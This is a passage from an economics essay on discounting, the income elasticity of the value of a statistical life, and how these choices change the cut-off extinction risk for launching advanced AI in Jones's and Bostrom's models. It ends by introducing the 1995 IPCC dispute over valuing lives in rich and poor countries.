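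Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, explain why the lower rate doesn't lead to endless delay. A government should look at the value of the life-years minus the cost, rather than the cost per life-year. If each life-year in the same program is worth $250,000 today (Jones's figure) and 2 percent more every year, starting now brings a net benefit of $1.5 million. In today's money, starting in ten years brings $1.52 million, in 50 years $1.31 million, and in 100 years $0.89 million. A short delay helps slightly because it lowers the program's discounted cost. A long delay hurts because this saving can never exceed $1 million, while the discounted value of the life-years keeps falling.

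If health is discounted at exactly zero, there is still a case for delay, which Fleurbaey and Zuber call a serious drawback of a rigid zero rate. They expect that a sensible government would stop postponing anyway, because the people it neglected would become worse off than later generations and gain a stronger claim to help. But a government that reasons this way is no longer using a fixed zero rate.

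They favor a low positive discount rate because they give priority to people who are worse off. In one version, the rate equals the growth rate of lifespans, which was about 0.7 percent a year over the past century. Under the same formula, the weight of an added year is inversely proportional to the length of the life it extends, so if AI had already doubled everyone's lifespan, one more year would count half as much as it does now.

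In *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies*, Claxton, Asaria and colleagues (2019) point out that a government can invest money it doesn't spend on health today, or use it to repay debt, and buy more health later. They therefore argue that the discount rate for health should equal the government's borrowing rate minus the yearly growth in what the health system pays for an additional QALY. If the government borrows at 3 percent and that price rises by 1 percent a year, the rate for health is 2 percent. Delay then brings neither a gain nor a loss, because waiting a year buys 2 percent more health, which is discounted at the same 2 percent.

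This price measures what it costs to produce health, whereas Gravelle and Smith use the value people place on health. *Budget allocation and the revealed social rate of time preference for health* argues that only the cost of producing health should affect the discount rate. Claxton, Paulden and colleagues (2011), in *Discounting and decision making in the economic evaluation of health‐care technologies*, trace the disagreement to whether the government is trying to maximize health itself or its value in consumption. The disagreement also depends on whether the health budget is fixed.

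In *Discounting future health*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves doubts that waiting would save the additional people. She argues that if a treatment is worth its cost today, a richer health system will pay for it in 50 years anyway, so the invested money would go to less cost-effective treatments. This reply is strong because it removes most of the apparent benefit of waiting, though it assumes that future governments set and spend their health budgets sensibly. The replies show that lives needn't be discounted at the same rate as money, but not that the right rate is zero.

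### Postponing AI

None of these papers is about AI, and the application that follows is an original extension of their argument, not one of their findings.

Postponing AI is like postponing the health program, except that waiting makes the launch safer instead of earning interest. Suppose AI would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. After 50 years the risk would be 0.1 percent, and the chance of success would have risen from 80 to 99.9 percent. If the benefit of a successful launch stayed the same, waiting would be better.

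The benefit to people alive today shrinks with delay, because many of them die while they wait. On Bostrom's assumptions (an average of 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with it), 71 percent of them would be dead after 50 years. Launching now gives them 1,120 expected years each, compared with 429 if the launch is delayed by 50 years.

Keeler and Cretin's condition matters a lot here because the number of existing people whom AI could save shrinks by 2.5 percent a year. This loss almost cancels the first year's gain in safety, so Bostrom's best delay in this case is only 8 months.

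If future people count as much as present ones, the benefit survives these deaths, because others will be born who can enjoy it. Suppose AI would double lifespans and so double the population, and a planner adds up all the life-years of the next 1,000 years without discounting. Measured in years lived by a population of today's size, launching now gives

0.8 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,600

and waiting 50 years gives

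50 + 0.999 × 2 × 950 = 1,948

On these assumptions, and ignoring the time the population would take to grow, the best delay is about 35 years, or about a century if the planner looks a million years ahead. Unlike in Keeler and Cretin's example, the wait ends even without discounting, because the chance of a successful launch can't rise above 100 percent, while an investment can keep growing.

The choice of whose lives to count thus changes the best delay from months to decades. A discount rate is a poor substitute for that choice. Greaves distinguishes between favoring people who are alive now and favoring health benefits that come soon. Caring only about existing people gives a government no reason to value their health in 40 years less than their health today. A 3 percent discount rate gives a year of life in 2100 the same weight whether it goes to someone who is a child today or to someone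 born in 2099.

Endless postponement could still happen for other reasons. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. People often give far more weight to the present moment than to even slightly later ones, so they might put off the launch each time the date arrived. The launch could also be postponed endlessly if the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

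### Less discounting in Jones's model

Jones subtracts the birth rate from the rate of time preference to get an effective discount rate, which can therefore be negative. Jones normally sets it at 1 percent but also tries −0.45 percent for an AI that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption. With a gamma of 2, the lower rate raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves mortality, but lowers it from 7 to 3 percent if it doesn't.

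The formula for welfare without AI shows why:

W = 7 / (r + m) − 1 / (r + m + 2%)

With a discount rate *r* of −0.45 percent and a mortality rate *m* of 1 percent, the first term (welfare with infinite consumption) is 1,273 and the second (the shortfall from it) is 39. Infinite consumption removes only this shortfall, which is 3.1 percent of 1,273. The shortfall is small because consumption grows by 2 percent a year even without AI, so people get close to the maximum within a couple of centuries. The more the planner cares about later generations, the less sense it makes to risk their existence to make people rich sooner.

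Longer lives, in contrast, benefit every later generation. If AI halves mortality, r + m falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. Welfare is then 7 ÷ 0.0005 = 14,000 with AI and 1,233 without it, so the cut-off is 1 − 1,233/14,000, or 91.2 percent.

Jones publishes the cut-offs for rates of 1 percent and −0.45 percent, and the other rows apply the same formula.

| Effective discount rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
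|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| −0.4% | 3.3% | 83.9% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| −0.49% | 2.9% | 98.1% |

With a gamma of 3, the result for halved mortality is almost the same, 91.0 percent at a discount rate of −0.45 percent. Jones chose that rate to keep the numbers finite. At −0.5 percent, welfare with AI becomes infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The 91 percent therefore mostly reflects how close the chosen rate is to −0.5 percent.

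It also depends on the faster population growth that lower mortality brings in this model. Jones argues that this isn't important and gives a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The example supports his broader claim that caring about the future can justify large risks. But it also shows that the increase from 50 to 91 percent does come from population growth. (Counting only existing people, with no births and no time preference, gives the 52.4 percent in the row for a rate of zero.)

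These cut-offs also assume that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality after 100 years, the cut-off drops only from 30 to 27 percent at a 1 percent discount rate, but from 91 to 39 percent at a −0.45 percent rate. An analyst who gives the distant future a lot of weight therefore needs a forecast of medical progress without AI.

Health economists face a similar problem, which they call the eradication paradox. If a government doesn't discount future health, wiping out a disease brings benefits forever, so even a small chance of success seems to justify neglecting every current patient. Fleurbaey and Zuber reply that humanity won't last forever, so the benefits aren't infinite. They add that spending a little more on current patients would usually delay eradication, not prevent it. The second reply also applies to AI, since a government that rejects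 it this year can still accept it later. The 91 percent figure is the risk worth taking to avoid losing longer lives permanently, and the risk worth taking to avoid a delay is much smaller.

### Discounting in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's discount rate is pure time preference, since his model has no births and already includes the chance of dying. At 3 percent, the 40 years people have left without AI count as 18.2, and the 1,400 years they would have with it count as 32.6. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97 percent without discounting to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. It falls to 35 percent if each additional year is also worth less than the one before, using Bostrom's middle exponent of 0.74. The next table uses his formulas to extend the comparison to other discount rates.

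| Discount rate | Cut-off if all years are equally good | Cut-off with an exponent of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 87% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the exact length of life after AI hardly matters. If all years of life are equally good, the cut-off would be only 45 percent even if AI abolished death.

The choice of rate is therefore crucial, but little evidence supports it. Bostrom treats 1.5, 3 and 5 percent as low, medium and high values. The Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide effort to measure ill health, originally discounted future health at 3 percent. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Murray and Acharya called that figure "entirely arbitrary" in 1997, and that later editions of the study dropped discounting.

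Greaves considers pure time preference for health irrational and doubts that public bodies should follow it, even if people have it. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount, because a program may fail or a better treatment may replace it. But most such uncertainty is no reason to discount the years a person loses by dying, since no later invention will bring that person back. The chance that humanity dies out for some other reason does justify discounting those years. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, put that chance at 0.1 percent a year. Discounting at that rate gives a cut-off of 93 percent in Bostrom's model.

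So an analyst who accepts Greaves's argument will get a result close to Bostrom's undiscounted figure. A government could still use a 3 percent rate because its citizens are impatient, but that impatience would then account for more than half of the drop from 97 to 35 percent.

Discounting can make the best delay longer or shorter. The table gives the delays for an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

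| Discount rate | Best delay if AI only lengthens life | Best delay if life after AI is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If AI only lengthens life, someone who would have lived another 40 years anyway gains nothing from the launch until those years are over, but would lose them if the launch failed. Discounting shrinks the distant gain more than the nearer loss, so someone who discounts the future more heavily is more cautious about launching.

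If AI also makes life better, part of its benefit starts at launch, so each year of delay means a year of ordinary life instead of a much better one. People suffer that loss right away, while the benefit of waiting, a better chance of surviving the launch, is spread over all the years that follow. Discounting reduces the later benefit more than the immediate loss, so an impatient person wants to launch sooner.

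Bostrom notes this reversal, and his formula also shows where it happens. Discounting brings the launch forward if life after AI is better than life before it by a factor of more than

1 + (m₀ − m₁) / k

where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates before and after the launch and *k* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. Neither the initial risk nor the discount rate affects this number. It is 1.23 if safety improves by 10 percent a year, 3.4 if it improves by 1 percent, and 1.04 if it improves by 50 percent. Restoring everyone to full health, which would make the remaining years about 1.3 times as good, is therefore just enough to reverse the effect at 10 percent.

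The reversal applies only to the timing of a launch. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting always lowers the cut-off. If life after AI is twice as good, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the cut-off from 99 to 72 percent.

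## How the value of life changes with income

Economists can discount life-years at a lower rate than money because a year of life becomes worth more money to people as they get richer. How much more depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage change in the VSL when income changes by 1 percent. Someone with twice the income has twice the VSL if the elasticity is 1, four times if it is 2, and about 1.4 times if it is 0.5.

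Models of AI risk need this number twice. AI would affect the whole world, but most VSL studies come from rich countries, so an analyst has to adjust the results for people with lower incomes. And if AI makes everyone much richer, the years of life it adds will go to people with far higher incomes than anyone in today's studies. Both adjustments use the same formula:

new VSL = old VSL × (new income ÷ old income)^elasticity

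The table starts from a US VSL of $10 million. Its last column assumes growth of 10 percent a year, which multiplies income by 7.4 in 20 years.

| Elasticity | VSL in a country with a tenth of US income | US VSL after 20 years of 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | $27 million |
| 1 | $1 million | $74 million |
| 1.5 | $316,000 | $201 million |
| 2 | $100,000 | $546 million |

### The elasticity in Jones's utility function

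Jones doesn't choose an elasticity, but his utility function implies one. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c) ÷ u′(c), the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more dollar. When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent, because v is defined as u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c). Meanwhile u′(c) falls by gamma percent. The ratio therefore rises by the sum of the two:

elasticity = γ + 1/v

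When v is 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 if gamma is 1, 2.2 if gamma is 2, and 3.2 if gamma is 3.

Most of this increase comes from an extra dollar adding less utility as people get richer, and little from life getting better. With a gamma of 2, doubling consumption raises the utility of a year by 8 percent, from 6 to 6.5, but cuts the utility of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. The dollar value of the year therefore rises to 4.3 times its earlier level.

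The elasticity also falls toward gamma as people get richer and v rises. It rises steeply as income falls. With a gamma of 2, it is 2.4 at half of US consumption and 4.5 at a fifth.

### What the studies find

*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) compares 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 68 labor-market studies. The estimated income elasticity of VSL is 0.72 for the United States and 1.08 for other countries. Journals are more likely to publish high VSL estimates than low or negative ones, and correcting for this lowers the US elasticity to 0.52 and raises the other slightly to 1.10.

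The elasticity also seems to be higher where the VSL is lower, at 2.58 among the lowest estimates in the sample and 0.35 among the highest. This is only indirect evidence about poor people, since Viscusi and Masterman sorted the estimates by VSL, not income. When they tested directly whether the elasticity changes with income, they found no significant effect. All of the 13 countries outside the United States except India and Pakistan had high incomes, so the figure of 1.10 mostly describes differences among rich countries.

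Surveys give similar results. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi) estimates an elasticity of about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) recommend an income elasticity of 1.5 for the value of a statistical life (VSL) in low- and middle-income countries. They reason that poor people spend more of their income on necessities, which leaves a smaller share for safety. At US values, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth nearly $1,000, which is most or all of a year's income in the poorest countries. They also set a minimum VSL of 20 times annual income, because a life should be worth at least what the person will earn in their remaining years.

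The evidence for an elasticity of 1.5 is thin. Robinson and colleagues found 26 suitable studies from 15 countries, none of which is still a low-income country. They discarded 12 of the 27 estimates as implausible and calculated the elasticity implied by comparing each remaining estimate with the US value. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with an average of 1.5. But one of their reasons for discarding an estimate was that the VSL was a larger multiple of income than in the United States. Any such estimate implies an elasticity below 1, so their method couldn't have produced an elasticity that low.

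OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* analyzes the largest dataset, with 3,870 estimates from 276 studies, and finds elasticities between 1.0 and 1.1 in most of its main models. For low- and middle-income countries alone, the elasticities range from 1.16 to 2.14. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises using an elasticity of 1, then checking whether the conclusion holds with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for others.

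An elasticity between 1 and 1.5 therefore looks reasonable for comparing countries today. Much less evidence exists on how the VSL changes as a country gets richer, which is what a model of AI-driven growth needs. OECD's estimate from changes within countries is 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which is too wide to be useful. (The accompanying text gives the estimate as 1.4.)

Estimates from the individual studies it reviews vary just as much. US wages from 1940 to 1980 imply an elasticity of 1.5 to 2. Chinese surveys from 2005 and 2016 imply 3, while Czech surveys taken five years apart imply 0.77. In Taiwan, wage data first suggested 2 to 5, but the figure fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 after researchers accounted for workers choosing their pay and risk together. If people also become more concerned about safety for reasons unrelated to income, these estimates wrongly include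 that change in the effect of income.

### Kaplow's puzzle

Under Jones's formula, the elasticity has to be higher than gamma. Economists who study saving and investment usually put gamma at 1 or more, and often at about 2. The VSL should then rise faster than income, and more than twice as fast if gamma is 2, but most US estimates of the elasticity are between 0.5 and 0.7. Louis Kaplow, an economist at Harvard Law School, drew attention to this conflict in 2005.

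The measured elasticities may be too low, which could explain the puzzle. According to the OECD, a study of US workers by Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak found an elasticity of about 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth and 1.2 for the highest-paid. Those figures would fit a gamma between 1 and 2. But Viscusi and Masterman's correction for publication bias lowers the US estimate, which makes the puzzle worse.

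Another solution is to replace gamma with more than one parameter. In Jones's function, gamma represents people's attitudes to both risk and uneven consumption, and it also determines how fast the value of life rises with income. Córdoba and Ripoll use a separate parameter for each attitude and show that the value of life can then rise in proportion to consumption (an elasticity of 1), even if people strongly dislike variation in consumption.

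The choice between these solutions greatly affects the cut-off risk for AI. If an analyst keeps Jones's function and chooses gamma to match the measured elasticity, an elasticity of 1.5 implies a gamma of 1.33, which raises the cut-off risk for 10 percent growth without longer lives from 4.9 to 14 percent. An elasticity of 1 implies a gamma of 0.83 and a cut-off of 80 percent. But if Córdoba and Ripoll are right, an elasticity of 1 is weak evidence of how fast extra consumption loses value, so it doesn't justify accepting an 80 percent risk. Their reading seems safer, since a gamma of 0.83 conflicts with most other evidence about how people treat money.

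### Rising health spending

Hall and Jones (2007) argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that people rationally spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer, because a third car or another television adds little to a rich person's life, while an extra year to enjoy what they own is still worth a great deal. The working-paper version projects that health will take up 33 percent of US spending by mid-century.

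The simplest version of the argument has the same form as Jones's formula for spending on AI safety. If *s* is the share of income spent on health, the best level satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × v

where effectiveness is the percentage by which 1 percent more health spending lengthens life. If effectiveness stays constant, the health share rises only if v does. Since v is the value of a life-year divided by consumption, that requires an income elasticity above 1.

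*Life and Growth*, Jones's summary of this research, reports that US health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent in recent years. It also reports that the share rose in every OECD country with data, so peculiarities of American health care can't be the whole explanation.

Raising s from 5 to 17 percent increases s / (1 − s) from 0.053 to 0.205, or 3.9 times. At 2 percent growth, income triples in 55 years. By this rough calculation, if v rose 3.9 times while income tripled, the elasticity of the VSL would be about 2.2, which matches Jones's function with a gamma of 2.

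The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation attributes the entire increase to rising incomes, when insurance, aging populations and new treatments also raise health spending. If higher incomes only doubled the ratio and other causes accounted for the rest of the increase, the elasticity would be about 1.6. Health spending is therefore decent evidence that the elasticity is above 1, but weak evidence that it is above 2.

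### Valuing years in a much richer future

For lives saved in the future, the elasticity matters only in combination with the discount rate. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a 2026 protocol for the World Health Organization by Pega, Momen and colleagues, projects that the global average VSL will rise from $3.76 million in 2024 to $9.77 million in 2100, adjusted for local prices. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, an elasticity of 1 would produce the same increase in about ten years.

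These values are higher mostly because an extra dollar will matter less to richer people. They don't mean that a future life matters more. A consistent analysis discounts future dollars for the same reason. With a gamma of 2 and pure time preference of 1 percent, the annual discount rate for money is 1 percent plus twice the growth rate of consumption, which is 5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 21 percent if it grows by 10 percent.

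The next table shows how much a year of life 20 years from now counts, compared with a year today.

| Method | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's utility function, gamma of 2 | 86% | 94% |
| Elasticity of 1, money discounted at 1% + 2 × growth | 55% | 11% |
| Elasticity of 1, money discounted at 3% | 82% | 406% |

At ordinary growth rates, the common combination of an elasticity of 1 and a 3 percent discount rate comes close to Jones's result. At the growth rates in AI models, it makes a year of life in 20 years count four times as much as a year now. Raising the discount rate to match growth while leaving the elasticity at 1 nearly eliminates the value of longer lives. Neither result reflects a considered view about future people. An analyst who expects very fast growth should either work in utility, as Jones does, or derive the elasticity and the discount rate from the same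 function.

### Incomes at which life has no value

Jones's utility function becomes unusable at low incomes because it implies that very poor people would be better off dead. With a gamma of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to the US average. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the utility of a year falls below that when consumption is less than one-seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year using Jones's average of $40,000.

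With a gamma of 3, the utility of a year of life is 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²), where *c* is consumption relative to the US level. It reaches zero when consumption is 28 percent of the US level. With log utility, a year is worth 6 + ln(*c*), which reaches zero only when consumption falls to 1/400 of the US level.

| Gamma | Utility is zero at | A year of life is worth one year's consumption at |
|---|---|---|
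| 1 (log utility) | $100 | $270 |
| 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

The last column shows a stricter test. In a note to a graph, Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life shouldn't be worth less than what the person consumes in it, because anyone would give up their consumption to be alive to have it. With a gamma of 2, the function fails this test below $11,400 a year.

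Many people live on less. Robinson and colleagues report that average income in Malawi was $1,120 in 2015, adjusted for local prices. If Malawians consumed all of it, the function with a gamma of 2 would give them a utility of −29 per year, compared with 6 for an average American. A planner who added up these numbers would count the extinction of Malawi's population as a benefit. The planner would also count an extra year of life for one Malawian as a loss, and would need to give nearly five Americans an extra year to offset it.

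Even above the threshold, the values are far too low. The next table gives the VSL as a multiple of annual income, starting from the multiple of 160 that Robinson and colleagues use for the United States. The Jones columns assume that people everywhere consume the same share of their income and have the same number of years left to live.

| Income per person | Robinson and colleagues | Jones, gamma of 1 | Jones, gamma of 2 | Jones, gamma of 3 |
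|---|---|---|---|---|
| $57,900 (US) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| $25,000 | 110 | 138 | 54 | 19 |
| $10,000 | 67 | 113 | 6 | negative |
| $5,000 | 48 | 95 | negative | negative |
| $1,000 | 21 | 52 | negative | negative |

Only log utility gives plausible values of life in poor countries, but with log utility the planner in Jones's model would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth. Higher values of gamma make the planner cautious, but they also give poor people's lives a negative value.

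This doesn't invalidate Jones's published cut-offs, which describe a population of average Americans. But nobody can extend them to the whole world by putting each country's consumption into the same function, because below the threshold the function implies that people would welcome certain death. Jones's inference that poor people would accept bigger gambles than rich people also fails below the threshold, though it may be true for someone with half the average US consumption.

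An analyst could choose a separate ū for each country to match local evidence. Suppose people who consume a tenth of the US average value a year of life at twice their annual consumption. With a gamma of 2, their ū would have to be 30, compared with 7 for Americans. The function would then imply that, with unlimited wealth, their lives could be more than four times as good as those of equally wealthy Americans, which nothing in the evidence supports.

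Changing the function itself is more promising. Cordoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond expected utility in the economics of health and longevity*, point out that the standard model can assign a negative value to poor people's lives, and show that separating the two attitudes that gamma combines fixes this. Models that count only expected years of life also avoid the problem, but they leave out the higher incomes that AI might bring to people who now have very little.

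## US values, income-adjusted values and one value for everyone

Advanced AI could kill or cure people in every country, but the $10 million VSL in Jones's models is based on what Americans will pay for safety. An analyst studying the whole world could apply the US VSL to everyone, or use value transfer, which adjusts the US figure for each country's income. The analyst could also give every life the same global average value, or start from what people in each country would pay and give extra weight to the gains and losses of the poor.

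### What value transfer gives

A transfer multiplies the US VSL by the ratio of the other country's income to US income, raised to the power of the elasticity. According to World Bank figures for 2025, national income per person was $88,810 in the United States and $14,244 worldwide. For low-income countries as a group, the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Low Income Countries* gives $837, which is GDP per person but is usually close to national income per person. The table starts from a US VSL of $10 million and uses the two elasticities that look most reasonable for comparing countries.

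| | Income per person | VSL at an elasticity of 1 | VSL at an elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $88,810 | $10 million | $10 million |
| World average | $14,244 | $1.6 million | $642,000 |
| Low-income countries | $837 | $94,000 | $9,100 |

The $9,100 value is only 11 times annual income. Robinson and colleagues set a minimum of 20 times annual income, which would raise the value to about $16,700.

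Over a wider range of elasticities, estimates for the poorest countries differ by a factor of several hundred. Viscusi and Masterman adjust a US VSL of $9.6 million to the income of the average low-income country. The result is $931,000 with the elasticity of 0.52 they estimate for the United States, $107,000 with an elasticity of 1 and about $1,000 with an elasticity of 2. The highest figure implies that someone who earns about $620 a year would pay $93, or 15 percent of that income, to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, call elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 "nonsensical" for populations much poorer than Americans. With an elasticity of 1, Viscusi and Masterman's values for 189 countries run from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda.

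Published global averages are higher than $1.6 million. The OECD recommends $2.7 million for the world and $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. The studies it reviewed gave a worldwide average of $5.5 million, but they came mostly from countries richer than the world as a whole, and adjusting for this halved the figure. Pega and colleagues get 3.76 million international dollars. International dollars adjust for the lower prices in poor countries, so incomes there look higher than at market exchange rates. An analyst comparing a VSL in international dollars with the cost of computer chips or researchers in ordinary dollars should convert one of them first.

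### When the gains and the risks fall on the same people

These differences are large, but they often cancel out because the value of a year multiplies both the gain and the loss. Suppose people have 40 years left and AI would add 20. At $10 million a life, or $250,000 a year, an American would gain $5 million if the launch succeeded and lose $10 million if it caused extinction. At $94,000 a life, someone in a low-income country would gain $47,000 or lose $94,000. Both would break even at a one-in-three risk of extinction.

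In Jones's model the value of life doesn't cancel out completely, because AI also raises incomes. The next table shows the cut-off risk recomputed for several values of v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The calculations use a gamma of 2 and AI growth of 10 percent (2 percent where only mortality changes). The second column shows the VSL that each v implies for someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left to live.

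| v | VSL at US consumption | Faster growth alone | Halved mortality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $16 million | 3.1% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| 6 (Jones) | $9.6 million | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | $4.8 million | 8.7% | 26.5% | 32.2% |
| 1 | $1.6 million | 18.2% | 28.4% | 39.8% |

A rough estimate of v is therefore enough for an analyst who thinks AI will mainly make people live longer, but not for one who thinks it will mainly make them richer.

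The last row also shows that an analyst who puts a global VSL into Jones's model but keeps American consumption would mistakenly raise the growth-only cut-off from 4.9 to 18.2 percent. The world-average VSL of $1.6 million equals 40 years of life at a v of 1 if the person consumes $40,000 a year, but people with the world's average income consume far less.

If consumption also falls in proportion to income, an elasticity of 1 leaves v at 6 in every country, and the cut-offs don't change. With an elasticity of 1.5, v is 2.4 at the world's average income, and the cut-off is 10 percent for faster growth alone and 33 percent with halved mortality. Jones's inference that poor people would accept bigger gambles for growth therefore depends on an elasticity above 1.

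(These calculations use a separate ū for each country. At the average income of low-income countries, an elasticity of 1.5 gives a v of about 0.6, which fails Rosen's test, so the transferred value is clearly too low there.)

### When lives are set against money

The result changes completely if the question is how much money to spend, because the dollar value of a life then appears on only one side of the comparison. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million lives on average in a world of 8.2 billion people. The table shows what that reduction is worth and how large a cut in risk would justify a delay that costs the world 5 percent of one year's income, or $5.8 trillion.

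| Value per life | Worth of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Cut in risk that justifies losing $5.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (US value for everyone) | $82 trillion | 0.007 points |
| $1.6 million (world average, elasticity of 1) | $13.2 trillion | 0.044 points |
| $642,000 (average income, elasticity of 1.5) | $5.3 trillion | 0.11 points |

The highest valuation is more than 15 times the lowest, and the case for spending changes in the same proportion. (With an elasticity of 1.5, averaging every country's own VSL would give more than $642,000, because the VSL then rises faster than income and rich countries pull up the average.)

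The $82 trillion can't be what the world's population would pay for a cut in risk of one-tenth of a percentage point, because it is 70 percent of the world's annual income. A person in a low-income country would have to contribute $10,000, or 12 years' income. With transferred values and an elasticity of 1, everyone would pay about 11 percent of one year's income, which is high but possible.

The choice of elasticity has a similar effect on Jones's spending model, which uses only American values. With an elasticity of 1, the VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, so a world that otherwise fitted the model would spend the same share of its income as the United States. With an elasticity of 1.5, the multiple at the world's average income is 60 percent lower, and the best level of spending falls from 15.8 to 5.9 percent of GDP. (Both percentages look too high because of the model's problem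 with units.)

Real decisions often involve both lives and money. Suppose a year's delay loses the $5.8 trillion in income and 62 million lives that AI would have saved. If every death counts the same, the delay has to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points to offset the deaths alone. Including the lost income raises this to 0.76 points at the US value, 0.79 at $1.6 million and 0.86 at $642,000. The VSL hardly matters here because the deaths make up most of the loss at all three values.

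### When some people gain and others only bear the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits of AI may go mainly to some countries, or reach them much earlier than others. If so, the value of life no longer cancels out of the cost-benefit comparison.

In a simplified world, one billion people earn $60,000 a year and seven billion earn $7,500, which makes average income close to the actual world average. Everyone has 40 years left to live, and AI would add 20 years for some or all of them. With an elasticity of 1, a year of a rich person's life is worth eight times as much as a year of a poor person's. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is worth almost 23 times as much.

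| Who gains 20 years | Cut-off with equal values | Cut-off with an elasticity of 1 | Cut-off with an elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Only the rich billion | 6% | 21% | 28% |
| Only the other seven billion | 30% | 19% | 11% |

For example, if only the rich gain, the world has 320 billion life-years without AI and 340 billion with it. If all life-years are valued equally, the cut-off is 1 − 320/340, or 5.9 percent. Weighting rich people's life-years by eight changes the totals to 600 billion and 760 billion and raises the cut-off to 21 percent.

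A planner who uses income-adjusted values would therefore accept a 20 percent chance of killing seven billion people who have nothing to gain. Those people would accept no risk, while the rich billion would accept a 33 percent risk if they counted only themselves.

In Jones's utility function with a gamma of 2 and a v of 6, no amount of money makes up for a 21 percent risk of death. This weakens economists' usual defense of a result like this, which is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Even if some amount were enough, the rich would have to pay it, and the calculation doesn't require them to.

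Income-adjusted values also make AI that mainly helps the poor look less worthwhile. If AI brought good doctors to people who have none but did little for those who already have them, adjusting for income would lower the cut-off from 30 percent to 19 or 11 percent. Equal values seem much easier to justify in both cases, because the planner is deciding whose lives to risk for someone else's benefit rather than how people should spend their own money.

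### A government that counts only its own citizens

National governments normally give most weight to their own citizens. This weighting doesn't change the highest risk they would accept if their citizens both gain the years and bear the risk. A US government that expected AI to add 20 years to the 40 each American has left would accept a risk of up to 33 percent, as would a world planner if everyone gained 20 years. Their limits would differ if only Americans gained the years but everyone bore the risk.

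Suppose an AI project would bring Americans $10 trillion in benefits, about $29,000 each, but carry a 0.1 percent risk of human extinction. The expected loss is 340,000 American lives, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each, so a government that counts only American lives would approve the project. The expected loss worldwide is 8.2 million lives. At income-adjusted values, those lives are worth $13.2 trillion, which exceeds the benefits. If every life is given the US value, the loss is $82 trillion, more than eight times the benefits.

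When a US government ignores foreigners, income adjustment makes the loss it leaves out look smaller. Americans are 4 percent of the world's population but have 26 percent of its income, so they account for 26 percent of the total when lives are valued in proportion to income. The government therefore leaves out 74 percent of the loss by that measure, and 96 percent if all lives count equally.

The same narrow view leads to too little spending on safety. A $5 trillion program that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth its cost to the world as a whole, but not to the United States alone. Poorer countries have even less reason to act on their own. For a low-income country of 20 million people, the program is worth about $1.9 billion at transferred values. Countries could solve this by sharing the cost. If the elasticity is 1, charging each country the same percentage of its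 income would leave all of them better off.

### The 1995 dispute over climate deaths

Climate economists argued publicly in 1995 over valuing lives differently in rich and poor countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, had asked a group of economists to estimate the social costs of global warming. The group valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life*.

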